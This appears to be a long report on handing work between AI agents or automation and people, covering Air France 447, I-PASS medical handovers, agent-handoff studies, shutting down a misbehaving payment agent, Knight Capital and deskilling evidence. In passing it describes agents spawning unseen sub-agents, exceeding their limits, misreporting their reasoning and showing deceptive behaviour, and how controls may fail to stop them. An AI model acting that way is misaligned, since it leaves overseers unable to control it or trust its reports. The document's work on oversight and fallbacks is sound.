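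The battery's charge is a poor warning too. After half an hour the battery is supplying 30 megawatts but is still three-quarters full. An alarm set to sound when a quarter of the energy remains would go off after 52 minutes, eight minutes before the battery runs out. A display would be more useful if it showed how much power the battery is supplying, how fast that is rising and when the energy will run out if the trend continues. Operators could then notice the problem within the first ten minutes.

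In a human crew, the pilot who is flying would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to handle, and Woods and Sarter apply the same standard to automation. They want displays to show when automation is having difficulty, when it is taking extreme action, and when two parties are competing for the same control. Simple alarms often sound too early or too late, and a signal that sounds whenever the automation makes a correction would soon become a nuisance. They recommend feedback that escalates in stages, but say the design still needs prototypes and trials.

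Woods (2025) has since applied this line of work to AI agents, proposing that they show what they will do next and adapt before they run out of capacity. An agent that gets past a failing tool by retrying it thirty times looks to its user like one making steady progress. Showing the user a count of retries would reveal the difficulty sooner.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the July 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings were first disturbed only about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so the handover was sudden but did not follow the slow, hidden decline that Woods and Sarter describe.

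The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot who was flying briefed the one who took the captain's seat while the captain listened. The BEA found no fault in this briefing that would have changed what followed. But the captain had not named a deputy in front of both copilots or left instructions for the storm zone ahead.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a light and a loud alarm, and then the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected too. The pilot flying said "I have the controls," and the other copilot acknowledged. They knew from the disconnection that something was wrong and that they had to fly by hand, but they did not know why. The flight control computers had detected a sudden drop in several speed measurements and rejected them, but no message on the crew's display gave this as the cause. The display listed only consequences, including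 the loss of automatic thrust and of some protections against flying too slowly. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was going too fast.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, losing speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds," and began reading out the messages, none of which led to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began, meaning that the wings were close to losing lift. It sounded for 54 seconds, and the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up. All three speed displays agreed again about 15 seconds after the warning began, so the original fault had cleared in roughly a minute, but by then the climb had put the aircraft in danger of stalling, which was a worse problem.

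At 2:11:37 the other copilot said "controls to the left" and took over. The pilot flying took control back almost at once without saying anything. The captain returned five seconds later, and the copilots told him they had lost control and "tried everything." The BEA judged that he could hardly diagnose the problem without having seen it develop, and that he had no time to question the copilots.

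The stall warning had meanwhile stopped, because the aircraft was at such an extreme angle that its computers treated the speed readings as invalid. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed, so the correct action seemed to trigger it. About 40 seconds before the crash, both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time.

*Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013) reports that Eric Geiselman, who led a later study of cockpit automation, compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up both hands and blurting "Your Plane!" to the copilot. The comparison only partly fits this accident, because the copilots did settle at the start who was flying. However, they didn't know the reason for the handover and had no shared plan, and the BEA says neither made his intentions clear to the other.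 The more experienced copilot also gradually took the lead without anyone formally transferring command.

A message that the airspeed was unreliable would have pointed the crew to the right procedure, but it might not have saved them. The BEA also blames the startling effect of the disconnection, training that had covered stalls only at low altitude, and practice scenarios that pilots knew in advance. Sometimes there is also no procedure to name. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist covered the malfunction. Without a checklist, the crew depends on an accurate account of what has failed and what still works.

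### What hospitals learned from structured handovers

Doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and hospitals have measured the effects of using a fixed pattern to do it. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists the five parts of the best-known pattern, I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness (which includes planning for what might go wrong) and synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the essentials. This restatement has the same purpose as asking an operator to name a first action.

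The first large study covered more than 10,700 admissions to children's wards at nine academic hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) by 30%. Along with a script, the hospitals introduced simulation and role play for doctors, trained senior staff to coach and to observe live handovers, and put up posters as reminders.

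In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and OToole (2023) then followed 2,735 trainee doctors at 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals. The programme ran in two waves of 16 hospitals each, and outside teams coached each hospital for about 18 months. Adverse events linked to handovers fell by 47%. The trainees reported these events themselves, so the fall may partly reflect changes in what they noticed or chose to report.

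Both studies compared hospitals before and after the whole programme. They are good evidence for the programme as a whole, but they can't show how much the five-part script contributed, so a control room that copied only the script should not expect the same gains. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers and found improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months, but no significant change in readmissions or the complications it tracked. Better handovers may not have helped these patients, or the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

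Keeping the habit is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An AI could easily fill in a form every time, but it is harder to reproduce the conversation in which two doctors with similar training can notice what the form has left out.

### Picking up an agent's unfinished work

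A person who takes over from an AI agent that has worked for six hours may find hundreds of changed files and a log of everything the agent did. They then have to work out from the log what is finished and what to do next.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work this reconstruction takes when one AI agent takes over from another. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software tasks and had a second agent continue. The second agent received the files alone, or the files plus the full log, notes in free prose, or notes under fixed headings. When both agents used the same model, the second needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone, 41 with the log, 53 with the prose notes and 55 with the notes under headings. The number of tasks it solved varied less, and the notes brought no statistically significant gain for two of the three models tested.

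The second agent needed the least effort when it had the full log, but an AI can read far faster than a person. The log added about 80,000 characters to the agent's instructions, while either kind of notes added under 3,000. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need nearly an hour for the log and two minutes for the notes. The interruptions also came early in fairly short tasks, so the log of a six-hour job would be much longer.

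Even a model that reads everything can misjudge the state of the work. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave models 739 artificial tasks that another model had begun. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, the best of the six models at these tasks, met every requirement.

| What the model received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
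| Most recent part of the log | 44.7% |
| Structured notes of the same length | 52.1% |
| Full log | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

The last row is a benchmark that no real handover can guarantee, because the researchers supplied the answers they were looking for. Still, the 27-point gap between the last two rows suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out the current state from the history. The best format also depended on the receiver. Structured notes lowered one model's score on tool-use tasks. Both studies support giving people a statement of the current state, but the receivers they tested were models, so they don't show how well people would use one.

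For a person, that statement could fit on one page. In this invented example, an agent has spent six hours replacing the control room's load-forecasting software.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Replace the forecasting model, but leave the live system alone until the night shift |
| Finished and checked | New model runs on the test server and passed all 212 tests at 13:40 |
| Finished but unchecked | Agent rewrote the weather feed at 14:10 and has run no tests since |
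| Tried and failed | Two repairs to the old weather feed, which loses readings in severe cold |
| Cannot be undone | Email to the weather supplier at 12:15 asking for a new data format |
| Still running | Retraining, due to end at 17:30 |
| Blocked | No access to crew records. Only the IT manager can approve it. Use last week's copy until then |
| Next step | Test the weather feed by 18:00 |

The handover should list failed attempts, because a successor who doesn't know about them may repeat them. In KC and Budathoki's study, agents given only the files used the most steps when they took over after a failed test and a first attempt at repair. The handover should also list finished work, because about a third of the interrupted tasks in the study were already solved and the second agent only had to avoid breaking them.

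The entry for blocked work should be an instruction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how firm constraints weaken as agents pass work along. In its experiments, the acting agent sees the handover note but not the full policy behind it. Under the baseline rules, that agent chooses a permitted alternative if the note contains an explicit block, but a caveat does not stop it. "Approval may be incomplete" is a caveat, whereas the table's version specifies the missing approval, who can give it and what to do meanwhile.

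An agent's account of its reasoning is less reliable than a record of its actions. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design proposal, would give the person the original request, partial results, the state at failure and the full conversation, plus a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. The summary could save time, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that a model's stated reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer. KC and Budathoki filled in some parts of the handover notes, such as changed files and the latest test command, directly from the log, and told the second agent to treat the notes as evidence to verify. People should get the same instruction, and each entry should link to the file or test behind it.

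*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) suggests also marking the decisions an AI made with incomplete information, though this is a research proposal that has not been tested. In its example, a port's AI reroutes a ship without a weather report while its human supervisors are cut off. When the supervisors reconnect, they should check that decision first.

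Commercial products mostly just pass the information on. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at customer-service agents from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that transfer a conversation to a person. The agents supply the history or a summary, but the paper found no evidence that any of them tests whether the person has understood it. A company could add such a test with little effort by asking the person to state the next step and anything they must not do.

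*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records how often users step in while an agent works on the web, when they do it, and how often the agent acts again afterwards. If the agent rarely acts again, users may no longer trust it, or they may only have stepped in near the end and finished the job themselves. An organisation that tracks this rate should therefore ask people why they kept control.

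### Briefing the AI when work goes back to it

When authority returns to the AI, the operators are the ones with information to pass on. Once the sensors in the control room are working and someone has approved the return, their message might be: "Rerouting passes to the AI at 19:30. Keep the hospital supplied first, then restore the northern villages. Keep every line below 90% of its limit until 06:00, because more ice is forecast. A crew is working on line 9, so leave it switched off until the crew chief phones. We set switches 12, 31 and 40 by hand, and 31 is jammed open."

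The message covers the goal, the limits and the local changes, and gives each temporary limit an end. Stating the end matters because an AI can easily draw the wrong lesson from a correction. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that human feedback may concern one action, a misunderstood goal, a general preference or the boundaries of acceptable help. If an operator switches off line 9 and gives no reason, the AI might switch it on again in ten minutes or avoid it for months.

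People should also state which earlier information no longer holds. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a port AI that keeps favouring a crane because of its good record, although recent wear has made the crane less reliable. In the control room, the AI's stored map still shows switch 31 as working.

Anyone who gives a new instruction in the middle of a task has to account for the work already done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents by inserting a new user message after they have completed a set proportion of a task. The later a change comes, the more there may be to reverse. A user who switches a trip from Porto to Lisbon after the agent has paid for a hotel needs to say whether to cancel the booking, and a good agent would ask if the user didn't say.

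The AI should confirm by listing its next few actions before it takes any of them. Repeating the instructions would be weaker evidence, because a model can have a correct record and still act against it. In two of the 114 cases Li and colleagues examined, the model updated a customer's address again even though the structured notes showed that it had already been updated. That error rate is low for address changes but too high for switching on a power line that people are repairing. If the AI's list includes switching on line 9, the operator can stop it before the order goes out.

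## Withdrawing authority from an AI, working without it and giving it back

An operator who sees a bad order on the AI's list can cancel just that order. Withdrawing the AI's authority altogether takes more work. It has three separate parts, which people often treat as one: stopping the AI from taking new actions, reaching a safe state, and switching to a *fallback*. A fallback is the way the work continues, at whatever reduced level is possible, when the AI has no authority or is unavailable. An organisation can stop its AI in a second without having reached a safe state or prepared a fallback.

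### What a stopped agent leaves running

Suppose a food wholesaler has an AI agent that pays suppliers, orders stock and books lorries. At 11:00 the finance manager finds that the agent has paid several invoices twice, and shuts it down. But the agent has already sent instructions to other computers, which will carry them out even though it is no longer running.

| Left behind | Where it is | What staff have to do |
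|---|---|---|
| 40 payments due to go out at 17:00 | The bank | Check each against its invoice and cancel the bad ones before 16:30 |
| A rule that reorders milk when stock falls below 200 crates | The warehouse software | Switch the rule off and order by phone |
| A second agent, started by the first, that emails suppliers about their bank details | The company's cloud account | Stop it and warn the suppliers |
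| A cancelled lorry with no replacement | Nowhere | Book another before the 14:00 hospital delivery |

The lorry is the easiest to miss because no system lists a booking that the agent was about to make. Stopping the agent caused this problem, since it would have booked a replacement a minute later.

The second agent is also hard to find. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that agents may start sub-agents or pass work down long chains that operators can't always see. The agencies also warn that the software tools agents use may act outside the area operators monitor.

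Once staff have dealt with all four items, the wholesaler is in a safe state for only a day or two. The drivers expect their wages on Friday and the hospital needs more milk tomorrow, so somebody has to take over the agent's work.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after an automated trading system malfunctioned and staff had no adequate procedure for stopping it. The system was ordinary software rather than AI. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had missed one of the system's eight servers when installing new code. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, the old code began sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes it turned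 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't display the firm's limits, raised no automatic alerts and wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. Assuming the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it.

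The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have worked before anyone understood the fault.

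Disconnecting alone would not have put Knight in a safe state. When the orders stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy those back. Knight lost money on these positions, and every minute of trading added to what it had to unwind. It settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

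### Withdrawing authority step by step

The wholesaler's procedure could have five steps:

1. Freeze new actions. The agent may finish the payment it is making but starts nothing else.
2. Revoke its access. Staff cancel its passwords, keys and open sessions at the bank, the haulage firm and the warehouse, and do the same for any agent it started.
3. Find and settle the actions in progress. For each one, a named person lets it finish, cancels it or reverses it.
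4. Confirm the result from records that the agent does not write, such as the bank's own list of pending payments.
5. Switch to the fallback, and tell suppliers and drivers whom to phone.

How long staff should wait between freezing an agent and revoking its access depends on what went wrong. If the agent has only been working from bad data, waiting a minute lets it finish a half-made booking. If it has gone beyond its limits, staff should revoke its access at once, even if that leaves work unfinished. In both cases staff need their own logins at the bank, or revoking the agent's access will also remove their ability to cancel the 17:00 payments.

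Revoking access can also fail without anyone noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions once, at startup, and then rely on the result. They treat this as an opening for attackers, but the same flaw would let a revoked agent keep working until the next check. They recommend keeping a register of approved agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any that aren't on it. They also recommend an expiry time on any authority that one agent passes to another. With both measures, the wholesaler could look for the second agent in the register, and that agent's permissions would expire even if nobody found it.

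Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. The agency warns that ending the agent's own process may not be enough, so organisations also need quick ways to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the AI model behind it. One reason, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), is that powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug.

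The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and the shortest-lived credentials that are practical. A separate identity lets staff shut out the payment agent without also shutting out the one that plans delivery routes. If the payment agent's credentials last 15 minutes, any that staff forget to revoke will expire within that time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency wants named people to be responsible for what agents do, and that formal guidance will replace the interim advice. These controls are sensible, but they act only on the agent and don't affect a payment already waiting at the bank, so staff still have to settle actions in progress separately.

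Staff should not rely on an agent's own report that it has stopped. In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases of agents exceeding their limits, some of which involved what the NCSC called "human-like deceptive behaviour". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and the NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter. The wholesaler can also use outside records, such as those of the bank and the haulage firm. Staff need to watch the logs and records for at least one full cycle of the agent's work, because an afternoon without activity would not rule out a job the agent had set to run at 02:00.

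The fallback has to start before all this checking is finished, because the hospital delivery leaves at 14:00. But a clerk who starts paying invoices at noon may pay one that is already in the bank's queue, repeating the agent's mistake. Until someone has checked the queue, clerks should pay only urgent invoices and look up each one at the bank first.

Some withdrawals of authority have to start automatically. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The UK government has warned that serious incidents with agents could unfold faster than existing response mechanisms can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. Knight's one-second margin also supports automatic stops for fast systems. For the wholesaler, a good compromise is to let software freeze the agent and leave the later steps to people.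 A mistaken freeze delays work by a few minutes, whereas cancelling 40 good payments by mistake could lose the company its suppliers' goodwill.

### Reverting to simpler systems in industrial plants

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice for organisations that run power stations, waterworks and other essential services. It covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of it concerns security, but several recommendations deal with working without the AI.

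The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. They give no figures, so each plant has to work out its own from the reliability of its AI and its staff. The agencies also tell operators to add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and emergency procedures. This is better than writing a separate AI plan, because the night shift will use the procedures it knows. Operators should also control when AI features in equipment are on or off, and the agencies suggest agreeing on the conditions with suppliers.

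They advise that the system that takes over from the AI can be "traditional automation or manual" control. A waterworks that loses its AI might go back to a simple controller that starts a pump when the tank falls to a third full and stops it when the tank is nearly full. This would waste some electricity, but it needs no judgement and nobody has to watch the pump overnight.

The agencies share Bainbridge's concern about lost manual skills. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. The operators in the ice storm could have done this by asking the field crews what they saw. But the agencies don't prescribe drills or suggest how often people should practise, so operators must work out the hardest part of the advice themselves.

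### A fallback that does less on purpose

A fallback plan that covers everything the AI did will usually fail, because the organisation no longer has the staff to do it all. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 600 invoices a day. Three clerks can each spend six hours a day on payments, and one invoice takes six minutes by hand, so they can pay 180 a day. If they start at the top of the pile, they may spend the morning on invoices that aren't due until next month while the dairy waits for its money.

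The wholesaler therefore has to choose in advance which tasks continue, slow down, need a second approval or stop.

| Task | With the AI | In the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and urgent invoices | AI pays the same day | A clerk pays the same day |
| Urgent payments over £10,000 | AI pays the same day | A clerk pays after a manager has checked |
| Routine invoices | AI pays the same day | Clerks pay when they have time, within ten working days |
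| Changes to a supplier's bank details | AI checks and accepts | Nobody accepts any |
| Haggling over early-payment discounts | AI negotiates | Nobody does it |

The second approval covers large payments because the clerks are busy and out of practice, and a large payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. Applying it to every payment would take so long that urgent invoices would go unpaid. Changes to bank details stop altogether because waiting a week does little harm and a hurried clerk is an easy target for fraud.

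Withdrawing only some of an agent's authority may be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend designing agents to keep some functions when others fail. For example, an agent whose only fault is paying twice could keep booking lorries. But if staff don't know what is wrong with it, they should assume its bookings may be faulty too.

Each fallback works only for a limited time. If 120 of the day's 600 invoices are urgent, they take the clerks 720 minutes. The manager's checks on 20 large ones take another 120, which come out of the same 1,080 minutes if one of the three acts as the manager. That leaves 240 minutes, enough for 40 routine invoices. The other 440 join a backlog, which grows by the same number each day. After ten working days the first of these become urgent, and the clerks would then need to pay about 560 invoices a day but can manage at most 180.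 This fallback therefore lasts two weeks, and the plan should state that limit beside the names and phone numbers. Temporary staff who need a week's training won't be ready for the third week if nobody phones the agency until the second Friday.

### Giving authority back in stages

Before the agent gets any authority back, someone has to find out why it paid twice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can return to one known to work. Staff have to choose the right version, unlike Knight's team, which removed the new code when the old code was at fault.

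Authority can then return in stages, with more evidence at each one. The figures here are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend payments, while clerks decide and pay | 300 recommendations without a mistake |
| 2 | Prepare payments, which clerks check and approve | 3,000 invoices in total without a mistake |
| 3 | Pay up to £500 alone, in office hours, with a daily cap | A month in which the bank's records show no double payments |
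| 4 | Everything it did before, including nights and weekends | |

The figure of 300 comes from the chance that an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will get 300 invoices right in a row, which is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, if mistakes are independent of each other. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take a clean run of 3,000.

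In the fallback, clerks handle 160 invoices a day, so they can compare the agent's recommendations with their own decisions on 300 invoices in two days. Reaching 3,000 at that rate would take 19 working days, but the fallback lasts only ten. If the clerks then move to the second stage, and checking a prepared payment takes two minutes instead of six, they can handle about 480 invoices a day even with the manager's checks. They would reach 3,000 on the eighth day, and the backlog would grow by 120 invoices a day instead of 440. But if clerks approve payments out of habit instead of checking each one, the 3,000 invoices provide no evidence of the agent's accuracy.

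The invoices also have to include the kind that caused the trouble. If the agent paid twice when a supplier sent the same invoice again, handling a thousand ordinary invoices correctly is little evidence that the repair worked. Staff should give the agent some repeated invoices during the first stage, while it can't pay anyone.

According to Turner, the NCSC suggests running experiments with agents during office hours at first, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This advice is for new deployments, as are the Australian Signals Directorate's similar recommendations on increasing autonomy gradually. It applies at least as well to an agent returning to service, because that agent has already failed once.

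Starting with low-risk actions is also sound, but people can misjudge which those are. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that, for agents defending computer networks, the agency advises automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means having the AI advise a person. The NCSC's Dave Chismon adds that research is still needed to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. A single £500 payment looks harmless, but an agent that makes a thousand by mistake loses half a million pounds, so the third stage has a daily cap.

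The finance manager should approve each move to a later stage, because the manager answers for the payments. The engineer who repaired the agent should explain the cause and demonstrate the repair, but shouldn't judge the repair. The clerks supply the comparisons but shouldn't make the decision either, because after a week of backlog they will badly want the agent back. Any clerk should be able to move the agent back a stage without asking permission, and returning authority should require a stricter standard than withdrawing it.

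Someone also has to remove whatever the fallback or the tests left in the system. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One trading desk mistakenly kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist but did not broadly consider whether its systems could send other kinds of incorrect orders.

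### What a manual alternative costs

Keeping people able to do the AI's work is expensive. Suppose the wholesaler spends £60,000 a year on practice time, spare software licences and a clerk it could otherwise do without. A week without the agent costs £300,000 if nobody can take over and £80,000 if the fallback works, so the fallback saves £220,000 each time. It pays for itself if such weeks happen more than about once every 3.7 years.

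This calculation gets harder to defend as the AI improves. If failures become half as frequent, the manual alternative looks like a waste, and a sensible accountant will propose cutting the £60,000 it adds to every budget. But by then fewer people will remember how to do the work, so a failure would cost more than £300,000, an example of Bainbridge's irony. The budget doesn't show this loss of skill, which becomes apparent only when the agent stops.

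Keeping people ready to do only the most important work is cheaper. Three clerks who can pay wages and 120 urgent invoices would prevent most of the harm from a short failure, and they need much less practice than a team meant to replace the agent entirely.

People can no longer do some tasks, though. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second on its worst morning, and traders working by hand could not match even a small fraction of that. Anthropic could not find people overnight to replace its roughly 30,000 agents. A plan that lists "staff take over" for such work is worse than one that leaves the entry blank, because managers will rely on it.

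This argument gives strong reason not to pretend that people can match the AI, but it is a weak case against having a fallback. A broker can stop trading and send its customers elsewhere. An AI company can pause its research, which would mostly hurt the company itself. A waterworks can use the simple pump controller. Another supplier's AI might also take over, although it won't help much if both systems use the same faulty data or the same cloud provider.

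Withdrawing authority from an AI is hard when the service can neither stop nor run on something simpler, such as a grid that only an AI can keep stable. Anyone who objects to that dependence should do so before the organisation retires its last manual system. Giving up the ability to work without the AI is a decision that belongs in the authority table, with a named person who makes it and answers for it. In practice, organisations often lose this ability without anyone deciding to give it up, when the last clerk who knew the old procedure leaves and nobody trains a replacement.

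## Why teams that never practise handovers overrate their readiness

An organisation can lose the ability to work without its AI and not know it. Suppose the AI in the control room has rerouted power for two years without needing help. Both operators did that job by hand for a decade before it arrived, and the grid has just had its two best years on record. If a manager asks whether they could take over tomorrow, they will probably say yes. The case for doubting them has five steps:

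1. The AI does the work that used to keep the operators in practice.
2. Their skills fade, and while the AI is running they lose track of what the grid is doing.
3. Two years of good results don't show how a handover would go, because there hasn't been one.
4. The operators and their managers stay confident anyway, or grow more confident.
5. The first real handover comes during an emergency, when a mistake costs most.

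The support for these steps is uneven. Researchers have studied fading skill and awareness the most, and they disagree about skill. The point about good results is more a logical argument than a psychological finding. The claim about confidence has had very little direct testing.

### How awareness goes

How much practice operators get depends on the interaction pattern. They get almost none if the AI acts alone, but they still do the job if it only advises them.

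People can lose awareness of a situation much faster than they lose skill. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that applies stored rules to a problem, that then failed. People with a weaker grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information. The laboratory task was too short for skills to fade, so even an operator who has practised recently can lose track of the situation.

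The National Academies describe a related "multitasking effect". Organisations often automate a task so that people can do other work, which then takes their attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, however, call the findings on drivers of partly automated cars mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more.

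The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. The National Academies cite it for what they call the "lumberjack effect", in which people with more automation do better while it works but may do worse when it fails. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning later reviewed. Across 16 of them, more automation went with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nine experiments also measured how people did after the automation failed completely and they had to work by hand. In those, more automation went with worse performance after the failure, with an average correlation of −0.34.

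In experiments where automation chose actions instead of only supplying information, the pattern looked much stronger, and the correlation with recovery was −0.90. That would matter a great deal for AI agents, but the figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis.

The analysis relied mostly on students. It also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so it can't show how much worse people did. The one experiment that measured recovery in air traffic controllers found no effect. But none of the 18 experiments trained people specifically for the automation's first failure, so in that respect the participants resembled a team that has never rehearsed.

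Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data of this kind can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If they are right, the people who run a control room can't judge its readiness from published studies and have to test their own operators.

### Which skills last

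Some skills fade more than others without practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they used. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

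Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and a test at one point in time can't show how much skill anyone has lost. If the same pattern holds for power grid operators, someone who hasn't rerouted power for two years would still know how to open a switch, but would have more difficulty working out which switch to open when a dozen readings are frozen. A drill that only asks operators to log in and open switches would test the skills they are least likely to have forgotten.

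The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

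*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond this study on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI, and calls the result an early signal. The study did not assign doctors at random, and the periods it compared were short. Differences in patients or season between the two periods may also have affected the result.

A larger trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

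| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors ended lower than they began, five ended higher and two stayed about the same.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it and may have had little skill to lose as a result. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect. All 13 had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial can't show what happens to the people Bainbridge worried about most, those who learn the job with an AI from the start.

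Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using the AI for some patients during the months in which their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once doctors work without the AI again. That is reassuring for a hospital that decides to give up its software, but much less so for handovers, because people are still used to the AI when it fails. An average over a hundred colonoscopies could easily hide a poor first week without the AI.

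Scheduled periods of manual work may slow the loss, though the National Academies cite only a single study for their effect on skills.

### Recovering from an AI's mistakes

A team can keep all its skills and still fail to use them because nobody notices the AI is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this under four conditions: with no AI, with the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, and with both.

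Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, which suggests that people can't count on an explanation to reveal the AI's mistakes.

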